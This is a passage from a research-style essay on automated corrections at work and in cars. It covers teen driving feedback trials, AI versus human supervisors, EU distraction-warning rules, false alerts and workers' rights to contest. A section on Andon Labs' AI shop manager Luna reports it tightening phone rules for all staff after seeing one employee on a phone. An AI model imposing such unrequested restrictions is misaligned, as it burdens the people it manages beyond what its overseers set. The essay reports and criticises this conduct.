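*In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that, unlike the fleet study, randomised individuals. The researchers recruited 16- and 17-year-olds who had received a ticket from six Ohio juvenile traffic courts, and analysed 240 of them. All had a device in the car, which recorded silently for a third of them. Another third heard a sound when they braked hard, accelerated suddenly or drove above 75 miles per hour. They also got a notification after any trip on which they had gone more than 10 miles per hour over the limit, and a report every two weeks. The remaining third got the same feedback, and their parents received the reports and training in how to discuss them without lecturing. The feedback and training lasted three months, and the researchers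 tracked the driving for six.

| | No feedback | Alerts only | Alerts and trained parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky events per 1,000 miles | 101.3 | 106.3 | 77.7 |
| Adjusted event rate, relative to no feedback | 1 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Share of miles spent speeding, relative to no feedback | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Share of miles above 75 mph, relative to no feedback | 1 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Driving alerts alone did not reduce the number of risky events, while alerts combined with trained parents cut it by about a third. But alerts alone reduced the share of miles spent speeding by 36%, and the further reduction with parents was too small to distinguish from chance. In an exploratory analysis of driving above 75 miles per hour, parents made no visible difference.

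A likely reason is that hard braking is over by the time the alert sounds, so the driver can only try to do better next time. A driver who hears a speeding alert can slow down at once, and can check the alert against the speedometer. Alerts may need less human support when people can easily check them and still have time to correct what they are doing.

It is unclear how parents contributed to the result. Yang and colleagues surveyed families about how often and how well they talked about safe driving, but the paper includes no analysis of the answers, and the researchers did not directly assess whether parents used the training materials. Teenagers may have driven more carefully because their parents would see the report, rather than because of any conversation with them. The families were also mostly white and well-off, and a parent's authority over a teenager differs from a supervisor's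 over an employee.

Signals have worked by themselves in other cases too. *Visual Feedback Effectiveness in Reducing Over Speeding of Moped-Riders* describes a simple visual warning that appeared when riders passed a speed threshold. Riders slowed down very quickly, and the change tended to last after the researchers removed the warning, even among aggressive riders. But the riders may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Bell and colleagues also cite three earlier studies in which working drivers got sounds, lights or reports without a supervisor's involvement, and all three found some improvement.

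### The same message from a person and from a machine

Unlike these driving studies, Schlund and Zitek's *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024) kept the message the same and changed only who delivered it. In two of its four experiments, with 157 and 117 participants, people thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or what they believed was an AI monitored them. Partway through, the monitor told them they were not producing enough ideas and should try harder. More than 30% of those with the AI monitor criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those with the human one. Those with the AI monitor also came up with fewer ideas.

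In another of the experiments, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Those who imagined monitoring by an algorithm felt they had less autonomy and said they were more likely to resist. The difference shrank when the researchers described the monitoring as a way to help workers develop rather than to evaluate them. A company can use monitoring for development without changing the software, but workers will believe that is its purpose only if managers don't use the scores for discipline.

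*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants, in which people were less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. One explanation the researchers tested is that people see AI as having less of a mind. AI supervisors therefore have less authority in at least one setting, but disobedience was desirable there. People might still follow a reasonable correction from an AI, such as a reminder to wear a seat belt.

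### Two kinds of evidence about human involvement

Human coaching helped the truck drivers, but Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, found that adding a human supervisor did not make AI monitoring more acceptable. In a preregistered experiment, a nationally representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults read about workplaces that were identical except for a new safety system. Human supervisors ran it in one version, AI alone in another, and both together in a third.

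Compared with human supervision, both versions with AI made the job seem less satisfying, less meaningful and less valuable to society. Nikolova had expected the combination to soften these effects, but it did not. Respondents thought the AI systems were as effective as human supervisors but showed less respect for workers' privacy and dignity. Their view of a fair wage changed little.

This is consistent with the driving study because the two made different comparisons. Bell and colleagues found safer driving after adding a person to a machine, while Nikolova in effect added a machine to human supervisors and found that the job looked worse. A truck driver might drive more safely after a good talk with a supervisor and still dislike having a camera in the cab.

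The studies also measured different outcomes. Nikolova measured what people thought of an imagined job, and her respondents knew little about it except the safety system, which probably made the system seem more important than it would after a year at work. Bell and colleagues measured what drivers did, but not how they felt about their jobs. If monitoring leads good drivers to quit, a study of how people drive could miss that harm entirely, especially one like theirs, in which new employees took over the vehicles of those who left.

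### Monitoring in general

Research on electronic monitoring also covers many systems that don't correct people, such as keystroke counters and call recording. Two meta-analyses reached nearly the same conclusions. In one of them, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it did increase stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was transparent and less invasive.

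Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*, found that electronic monitoring had correlations of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour such as breaking rules. These effects are small; monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people, for example. But an average can hide large effects in badly run workplaces and none in others.

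In a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, described in Scientific American, those who felt watched reported more pressure and stress and less autonomy and privacy. Workers who are already stressed may be quicker to notice surveillance, so the study cannot show how much of the stress the surveillance caused.

The case for monitoring is strongest in jobs where people work alone and mistakes can kill. Road incidents killed 1,157 US workers in 2014, a quarter of all those who died from workplace injuries. A supervisor cannot sit in every truck, and without the cameras there would have been no clips to coach from. The meta-analyses found little or no change in performance, but this is weak evidence about crashes, because a driver who slows down may deliver fewer parcels. The same research gives a warehouse manager who wants more scans per hour much less reason to accept the extra stress.

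### Working for a language model

A few people now take instructions from a language model at work. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, lets models run small businesses. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it aims to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. The lab signed a three-year lease for a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the two full-time workers are formally employed by the lab, with guaranteed pay.

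Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how Luna, an AI manager then running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, dealt with an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. For months it issued increasingly firm warnings and arranged extra training, without taking action under the employee's contract. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

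In the months before the dismissal, which many headlines described as an AI firing a person, Luna kept correcting the worker for lateness. The corrections had no consequences, and the lateness continued. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. This is one employee, and some people are late for human managers too. Guaranteed pay also gave the worker less to lose than most, so the shop is a poor model of a warehouse where people can lose their jobs over low scores.

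Luna has also corrected all staff for one employee's behaviour. According to Claw Times, relaying an NBC News report, Luna saw in a security-camera image that an employee was using a phone during a quiet hour, then tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. Petersson said this felt "dystopian". A human manager in the shop might have noticed that there were no customers to serve.

At the lab's café in Stockholm, the staff correct Mona, the AI manager. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest orders on a shelf visible to customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". Employees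 who have seen such mistakes have good reason to check Mona's other instructions before following them, much as students checked unreliable alarms in the laboratory.

Reactions in San Francisco were harsher. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported that other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting". That fits the results of the vignette experiments, but nobody has published figures on how often Luna's staff follow its instructions. By December 2026, Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. A better model may remember its own attendance policy, but as long as people at Andon Labs make the final decision on dismissals, the effect of its warnings will depend on how seriously those people take them.

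## What does a wrong correction cost?

A wrong correction briefly distracts the person who receives it, and does more harm if they act on it. It can affect other people too. If drivers stop heeding a warning because it is so often wrong, a later correct warning may not protect the cyclist in front of them. If they switch the system off, whoever paid for it gets no benefit. And if an employer keeps a record of alerts, a camera's mistake can affect a worker's score or pay weeks later.

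The EU's distraction warning shows most of these problems because it reaches ordinary drivers, who may turn it off. All new cars and vans have needed one since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

### What the EU rule requires

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the system to track the driver's gaze and warn a driver who looks down for too long, for instance at their lap or the gear shifter. The time limit depends on the vehicle's speed.

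| Speed | Longest look down before a warning | Distance the car covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to just under 50 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 to 83 metres |
| 50 km/h and above | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres at 50 km/h, 126 metres at 130 km/h |

These are maximum times, so a manufacturer may warn sooner. It may also add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that it has declared in advance. The driver must be able to turn off the warning, the whole system or either one, and the manufacturer decides which, but the system must come back on every time the driver starts the car. The warning must be visible and include a sound or a vibration, so the rule doesn't require a beep.

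The rule requires manufacturers to minimise false alerts in real driving but sets no limit on them. In the approval test, a driver looks at a series of points, such as a knee or the glove box, and the car fails if it does not alert the driver in time in three trials at the same point and speed. Testers do not count alerts given to an attentive driver. The system must judge the driver attentive for at least 15 seconds before each trial, so a car that beeped constantly could not complete the test. A car with a false alert every few minutes could still pass. The test driver has no glasses, hat or beard unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise.

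The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) describes the technology as relatively immature, and so limits the rule for now to long visual distraction. By July 2027 the Commission intends to adopt requirements that follow the technology's progress, which could cover repeated short glances and drivers whose minds are elsewhere. A camera can't see what someone is thinking about, so warnings about mental distraction will probably be wrong more often.

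### Six cars on a ten-mile loop

*Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), from the British magazine What Car?, reports a test of six new cars with driver-monitoring cameras. A driver took each car around a ten-mile loop of main roads and country lanes, watching the road as much as possible on the first lap and deliberately looking away on the second.

The Mazda, Lexus, Kia and Volvo gave no false distraction alerts on the attentive lap. The MG HS gave two and the Leapmotor C10 gave three. Both sounded an alert because the driver had glanced at the instrument panel to read a different warning.

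The rule did not require some of these alerts. The MG gave one when the driver glanced out of their window before a manoeuvre, which the rule does not count as distraction. Its other false alert came after two seconds, when the law would have allowed 3.5. The Leapmotor's extra alerts did not come with better detection. On the second lap it gave no warning when the driver looked down into their lap for three seconds, while the Mazda gave one within that time. Catching more real danger means accepting some false corrections, but these seem to have brought no such benefit.

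Highways News' *UK drivers likely to shut off ‘intrusive’ EU-mandated features* reported that the magazine found half of the systems intrusive enough that drivers would probably turn them off. The magazine's own write-up shows false alerts in two of six cars. A single lap is also a small sample, since a car that averaged one false alert every ten miles would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing a ten-mile lap without any.

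Some drivers also get more false alerts than others. The reviewer in Motoring Research's *Leapmotor C10 review* wore sunglasses on a sunny day and got a distraction alert about every ten seconds until they took the glasses off and drove with the sun in their eyes. To stop the warnings in the Lexus, What Car?'s driver had to raise the seat so that the camera could see their eyes. The approval test would miss the sunglasses problem if the test driver wore no glasses.

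### When the correction turns the wheel

A false beep distracts a driver for a moment, but a system that steers can cause danger directly. For *Is technology ruining new cars?*, Michael Passingham of the consumer organisation Which? spoke to Eileen, a 75-year-old driver whose Hyundai corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to get past parked cars. She said it was "terrifying" to feel the wheel spin and the car begin to swerve. Richard Schram, technical director of the crash-testing body Euro NCAP, told Which? that some lane systems had proved overly aggressive and created additional risks.

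Passingham drove 11 cars in three months and saw some benefit even in systems that were wrong, because they kept him alert. That may hold for an experienced tester who expects mistakes. Eileen said she had seriously considered buying an old car without the technology.

### How many drivers switch it off

Research on drivers switching off safety systems has focused most on lane keeping, which nudges the steering when a car drifts. FIA Region I, the motoring federation's branch for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, surveyed more than 13,500 members of European motoring clubs. Which? surveyed UK car owners. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) reports a survey paid for by a British dealership group. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports a German Road Safety Council survey of truck drivers.

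| Survey | Who answered | What they said about lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| FIA | More than 13,500 European motoring-club members | Nearly a third do not use it; another third turn it off |
| Passingham | 1,584 UK car owners, January 2025 | 42% turn it off at least some of the time |
| Carscoops | 1,350 UK drivers, summer 2026 | Nearly 18% avoid it |
| ETSC | More than 500 German truck drivers | 56% turn it off |

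I suspect the two British figures differ mostly because the questions were different. Someone who turns lane keeping off on narrow lanes but leaves it on for the motorway would count towards the 42% but perhaps not the 18%. Among the truck drivers, more than half found frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, but a lack of instruction may also have played a part, since about 32% had received no briefing on how the systems worked.

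All four surveys record what drivers say they do, not measured behaviour. What Car? measured how the cars behaved, and its consumer editor predicted that drivers would probably switch off the worst systems. The closest evidence to measured use is from the US, where IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports how often cars had the feature switched on. The rates were substantially lower for the two manufacturers that kept visual and audible alerts than for the others. Aimee Cox, the lead researcher, said newer designs were a lot less annoying and also a little harder to turn off, so it is unclear how much of the drop in opting out came from drivers minding the system less.

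Nobody seems to have published measurements of how drivers use the EU distraction warning since it became compulsory in all new cars. The 2026 British survey overlapped with the change, but Carscoops' report on it gives no figure for distraction warnings. In the earlier Which? survey, 32% of owners said they turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring at least some of the time.

Early press reaction to the EU's requirement for driver-facing cameras in new cars was mixed. The German news report *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (ntv, 2026) said that the beeping annoyed testers but that data-protection specialists were satisfied. *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (The Next Web, 2026) found privacy advocates warier. The rule bars the system from identifying the driver or keeping data it doesn't need to function.

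### What silence costs

The case for tolerating false alerts is that a crash does far more harm than a needless beep. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) reports US data in which automatic emergency braking cut rear-end collisions by 50%. Forward-collision warning alone, which depends on the driver responding, cut them by 27%. The paper also cites an international study that estimated that lane keeping cut crash rates by 19.1%, the most of any system it covered. If that study compared cars with and without the feature, as crash studies usually do, its estimate includes drivers who had switched lane keeping off, and the benefit to those who leave it on would be larger.

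Haghani and colleagues recommend driver monitoring too, but they give no crash figure for it. The Commission estimates that distraction causes 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe. Warnings could prevent only some of those crashes, because the system has to detect the distraction and the driver has to look up in time.

A rough calculation shows why regulators might accept frequent false alerts. Suppose a car gives one false alert every ten miles, its owner drives 10,000 miles a year, and the system prevents one injury a year for every 1,000 cars. Those 1,000 drivers would hear a million false alerts for each injury prevented. At one second each, the alerts would take up about 278 hours of attention, or 17 minutes per driver a year, which many people would think worthwhile.

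The calculation assumes that every driver keeps the system on and still responds to it. If half of them switch it off, half the benefit is lost, including the benefit to people outside the car, who had no say in the decision. Drivers who leave it on may also stop responding if most alerts are false, as in the cry-wolf experiments. A false alert therefore probably does more harm by making drivers less likely to respond to later alerts than by taking up a second of their time.

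Switching off one system can also disable a better one. Passingham found that in many cars, drivers can't turn off routine lane keeping without also turning off the emergency version, which should act only when a crash is close. A driver tired of being nudged on country lanes may have to give up both.

Drivers' preferences are a poor guide to which systems prevent crashes. In the survey behind FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2026), 69% of drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, frequently or always, and only 12.8% switched it off. Haghani and colleagues cite an 8% increase in crash rates with adaptive cruise control, possibly because drivers rely on it too much. Because drivers like systems that make driving easier and resent ones that interfere, a manufacturer that removed every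 feature its customers disliked could make its cars more dangerous.

### Why manufacturers have tolerated false alerts

Manufacturers have had more to lose from missed hazards than from false alerts. Under the EU test, a car can lose its approval for failing to give a warning, but not for beeping at an attentive driver. Insurers add to this pressure. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle risk for British insurers, told Which? that making a car as safe and insurable as possible and minimising false interventions are often "conflicting goals". He also said the newest lane systems had improved massively. Expensive cars with more sensors and road testing show that manufacturers can reduce both kinds of error by spending more.

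Safety ratings gave manufacturers a reason to fit these systems but not to make them pleasant to use. Michiel van Ratingen, then Euro NCAP's secretary general, complained in 2023 that some companies had installed the technology just to get the points. Euro NCAP has since added on-road performance and driver acceptance to its 2026 tests, so false alerts should begin to count against manufacturers.

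Bad reviews can also hurt carmakers. Auto Express reported that Leapmotor developed a fix within six weeks, including a drop-down control, after criticism of the C10's driver aids and how hard they were to turn off. Making the aids easier to turn off spares drivers false alerts, but drivers also lose the correct alerts while the aids are off.

### When the mistake goes on a worker's record

A false alert in a private car has no further effect once the beeping stops, but an employer's camera or tracker may save it as an event and count it towards a score. The Domino's and Amazon drivers complained of losing points for emergency braking or for a beard scratch mistaken for a phone call. Complaints like these don't show how often such errors happen or how many people have lost pay or work over them.

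In the truck study by Bell and colleagues, observers removed the harmless clips, 55% of the usable ones, before supervisors coached anyone. If a company instead scored drivers directly on events from an equally sensitive camera, more than half of the events counted against them would be harmless.

Even a low rate of false events can do damage when an employer sets a fixed limit. Suppose a company writes up any driver with five or more events in a week, and the camera wrongly records two a week on average, at random. A driver who never does anything wrong would reach the limit in about one week in 19, and would have a 94% chance of at least one write-up in a year.

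An ordinary driver would suffer more. Someone who brakes too hard three times a week on average would have about an 18% chance of a write-up in a given week if the camera made no mistakes. If the camera also recorded two false events a week, the chance would be 56%. The driving is the same in both cases, so the camera's errors would cause most of those write-ups.

Real errors are probably less random than this. A camera that misreads sunglasses will make the same mistake about the same driver every sunny day, and a tracker that penalises hard braking will penalise drivers on crowded routes more than those on empty ones. An average of two false events per driver per week could mean none for most drivers and ten for a few. Those few would look like the company's worst drivers, and a manager who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect the camera.

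## Does a right to contest corrections change how people respond?

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a correction and have it changed. It could increase compliance directly, if people accept corrections more readily when they know they can get wrong ones changed. It could also help indirectly, if objections lead the operator to fix the system so that later corrections deserve more compliance. For example, a manager who sees only the scores from a camera that monitors drivers will go on trusting it unless drivers can object and someone looks into their objections.

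Researchers have good evidence that people prefer an algorithm they can adjust. Researchers studying appeals have mostly asked whether people find the process fair, which doesn't show whether people heed the next correction.

### Overrides, appeals and challenges to the rule

A person can override a correction when it arrives, appeal its entry on their record later, or challenge the rule or threshold that triggered it.

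| Form of contest | What the person can gain | What the operator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Override in the moment | They carry on as they think best, though the event may stay on record | Which corrections people reject, and why if they give a reason |
| Appeal against a recorded event | A corrected record, score or decision, usually days later | Which events the system got wrong, if someone checks them |
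| Challenge to the rule or threshold | A different rule for everyone under it, often after months or years | Whether the standard suits the work |

A van driver can ignore a beep about a phone they aren't holding, but the event can still lower their score until someone accepts an appeal. An appeal does little for a person if the record is accurate but the rule is bad. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers. The system cut their access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been sick or on strike. Checking the log would only have confirmed that the couriers had missed the shifts.

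Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that to challenge a rule, people need to know why an organisation developed and deployed the system, as well as why it reached a particular result. A delivery driver who learns that hard braking lowered their score can dispute whether they braked hard, but to dispute whether hard braking should affect the score at all, they need to know what the employer wanted the score to achieve.

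A right to override also means little if workers risk being penalized for using it. Human Rights Watch's research in a dozen countries included platform drivers who said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk (Simet and Bacciarelli). The app would record these drivers as complying.

### Giving a reason before overriding

Some hospital software asks doctors to justify an override before they can proceed. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports, from earlier research, that requiring clinicians to briefly justify exceptions has reduced inappropriate prescribing, while enforced "hard stops" disrupt clinical work and often lead to unsafe workarounds.

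A prompt could work because doctors who have to state a reason notice when they don't have a good one. It could also work because complying is quicker than typing a reason, in which case it would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. Reviewers nearly always sided with doctors who overrode allergy alerts, so a prompt on those alerts would mostly slow down doctors who were right, whereas one on the highest-priority interaction alerts would mostly slow down doctors who were wrong. A trial would therefore need to count patients who went without a drug they needed, as well as any fall in inappropriate prescribing.

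The written reasons can help the hospital improve its alerts, but only if somebody reads them and doctors mean what they write. A doctor who promises every time to monitor the patient may be writing that only because it is the easiest way to dismiss the prompt.

A doctor can't override a hard stop but may still disagree with it. A doctor who is sure that the patient needs the blocked drug may phone the order through or enter it as something else. The software then can't check the real order for other dangers, and the hospital's records make it look as if the doctor complied. An override with a stated reason would at least have recorded the disagreement.

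Cenacchi and colleagues also tested a confirmation step in 480,000 simulations based on 276 clinical interviews. Simulated psychologists accepted or changed an AI's assessment of depression and post-traumatic stress. The step raised acceptance by 23%. But the program turns an override into an acceptance whenever the simulated psychologist's inclination to override falls below a set level. Adding friction was therefore almost certain to raise acceptance, so the result is weak evidence about real psychologists.

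### A little control over the algorithm

Reason prompts make it harder to depart from a machine's advice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied the effect of making it easier. In their first experiment, 288 people forecast the percentile scores of 20 high school students on a maths test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could base their bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

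When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own, 73% chose it.

People were more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of five and 68% with a limit of two. An adjustment of two percentiles is trivial next to an average error of 17.5, so people in the last group had almost no power to correct the model's mistakes. Those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only five on average.

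In a further experiment on what people do after seeing the model err, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to a method for their first 10 forecasts, then told them how far off the results were. People who could not change the model's forecasts became less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the others'. People who could adjust the forecasts did not lose faith in the same way. Of those who had some control in the first round, 30% chose to rely on the model completely in the next, compared with 12% of those who had none. This experiment comes closest to showing that a chance to contest in one round raises compliance in the next.

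Unlike supervised workers, though, the forecasters had nobody monitoring them and could drop the model if they disliked it. They also had no information that the model lacked, so their changes often made the forecasts worse. In a second forecasting task, with 1,040 people, those who could completely overrule 10 forecasts chose the model about as often as those who could only make small adjustments. The people who could overrule forecasts did no better than those who could not change any, partly because they strayed further from the model.

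Workers often know something that the sensor missed. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts made the forecasts more accurate, while their small adjustments were unnecessary. A driver who is corrected for braking hard to avoid a child needs the correction cancelled, and a small adjustment to the score would not help.

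A small amount of control can be enough to make people accept a system, which also creates a risk. If people forgive a model's errors because they can move its output by two points, an employer with a bad system could add a nearly useless setting and get workers to follow more of its wrong corrections.

### Appeals and the sense of fairness

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday, and to rate how fair the process was. They separately varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human expert oversaw the process, and whether Kim could contest either the decision or the decision-maker.

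Explanations made people think Kim had received fairer information, and the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Both effects were substantial. The right to contest accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings of the procedure that the other factors didn't explain. Human oversight made no detectable difference, and the results were about seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one.

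The right to contest mainly convinced people that the bank could correct its decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without a right to contest, and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the form of the right. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. People evidently recognised that Kim could appeal but didn't think Kim had much say.

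Yurrita and colleagues did not find that explanations made an appeal more valuable, although in theory they should, because it is hard to argue with a decision when you don't know the reasons for it. Their participants only read about Kim's right to contest and never had to write an appeal, so they may not have noticed how much they would have needed the explanation.

Yurrita and colleagues, however, cite a study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer. They also cite conflicting results on human involvement. Nagtegaal found that combining people and algorithms could make management decisions seem fairer to public employees, while Wang and colleagues found no evidence that such a combination seemed fairer than full automation. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later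 paper from the Delft group, examines how the choice of human decision-makers affects perceived fairness.

Most of this research measures only whether people judge a procedure to be fair. A person who thinks a procedure is fair might take its next correction more seriously, but Kim received one refusal and had nothing to comply with afterwards. Frequent corrections also make appeals more burdensome. In the earlier example of a camera that wrongly records two events a week, a driver who spent ten minutes on each appeal would spend about 17 hours a year appealing. Many drivers would let the errors stand until one led to a write-up, and by then the evidence might be gone.

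### What EU law lets a worker demand

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, a set of rights against automated management. The official text on EUR-Lex includes these:

| What the worker can demand | When the platform must provide it |
|---|---|
| Information on what the system monitors and how it affects decisions | By the first working day, before relevant changes, and on request |
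| An explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and a contact person to discuss it with | Without undue delay |
| Written reasons for a suspension, a refused payment or a similar decision | By the day the decision takes effect |
| A review of the decision, with a written reply | Within two weeks of the request |
| Correction of a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or compensation if correction is impossible | Within two weeks of the decision |

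The last two deadlines are poorly aligned. A courier who asks for a review ten days after a decision may wait until day 24 for a reply, although the platform should have corrected any infringement by day 14. The duty to correct also covers only decisions that infringed the courier's rights, so the courier and the platform could disagree about whether it applies to a decision that was merely harsh.

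Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end an account. To keep this person from simply approving the system's decisions, platforms must give the staff who oversee the system enough training and authority to override it, and must not punish them for doing so. Couriers who complain have similar protection. If a platform dismisses a worker who has exercised these rights, and the worker can show facts that point to retaliation, the platform must prove that it had another reason.

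The directive also provides ways to challenge the rules themselves. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before making substantial changes to their systems, and must evaluate the effects of individual decisions with them at least every two years. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay reasonable costs for an expert to help the representatives. On paper, a single successful appeal can also force a change for everyone, because a platform whose decision infringed someone's rights must take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which can mean changing or abandoning the system.

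These rights give workers little help when a correction arrives. A courier can ask why the app lowered their standing, but the listed rights don't include ignoring an instruction during a dispute. The directive applies to digital labour platforms, so it doesn't cover employees of an ordinary warehouse or van fleet.

Most couriers can't rely on the directive yet either. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian news report by Haász (2026) that draws on EUobserver. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three countries, without Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the requirements, while eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Stawiska (2026),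 in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions fear some governments will weaken existing labour laws. Until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to employers of all kinds. It forbids companies to let an algorithm alone make decisions that significantly affect someone's life, as Gore-Langton (2026) explains in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. People subject to such a decision can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Yurrita and colleagues note that the GDPR does not explicitly guarantee them an explanation, which they would need to contest a decision properly.

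The Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for breaking the rule on automated decisions and telling drivers too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without human review, and that Uber has appealed. A driver whose account Uber deactivated in 2018 therefore waited about eight years for a ruling that is still not final.

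The rule is also easier to avoid for smaller decisions. If a manager at a van company signs every write-up, the company can say that a person decided, even if the manager looked only at the scores.

### Does easy contest invite gaming?

An employer might object that people will contest everything if contesting is easy. A driver who ran a stop sign loses nothing by blaming the camera, and each claim takes up a reviewer's time. If an appeal also delays the penalty, drivers have a reason to appeal even hopeless cases. Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel to silence a reminder, and monitored drivers could learn to press "contest" just as automatically. Employers can't simply punish couriers who lose, because the directive protects them from adverse consequences for complaining.

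The forecasting experiments offer some reassurance that people won't abuse a right to contest corrections. Participants were allowed to adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles but used only about half of that. However, they earned more for being accurate, whereas a driver benefits from winning a false appeal.

Evidence from platform work suggests that many challenges have merit. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas (described by Simet and Bacciarelli), nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports, and a company may sometimes restore an account without having found a mistake. Even so, wrongful deactivations seem to be a bigger problem than frivolous appeals.

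Contest records can also help managers tell gaming from a faulty rule, because the two tend to leave different patterns. Suppose a depot's cameras record 200 events in a month and drivers contest 40 of them. If one driver filed 25 of the 40, about events all over the city, the manager should probably look at that driver. If 25 drivers each contested one event at the same junction, the camera may be reading a speed limit sign meant for a side road. Drivers could agree to contest events at that junction, as warehouse workers share tricks, but watching a few clips would show whether the camera was wrong.

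The records are much less useful for estimating how often the system is wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 200 events are false, and that drivers contest 30 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones. If reviewers judge every case correctly, 75% of contests succeed, although only 30% of events are false. Dividing the successful contests by all events gives 15%, half the true rate, because drivers did not contest the other 30 false events. To estimate the true rate, someone also has to check a random sample of the 160 uncontested events, about 19% of which are false.

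Drivers also have no reason to report errors in their favour, such as a camera failing to notice their phones. An operator who raised the alert threshold after every batch of successful contests would get fewer complaints but miss more dangers, even if every driver had contested honestly.

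## When should an AI supervisor speak, and how firmly?

Raising the alert threshold reduces false corrections but means missing more dangers, so an operator has to decide how many false corrections to accept for each danger caught. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. The rule medical researchers developed for that decision also applies to corrections, but people respond differently to a system that is often wrong, which complicates the rule considerably.

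### The basic threshold

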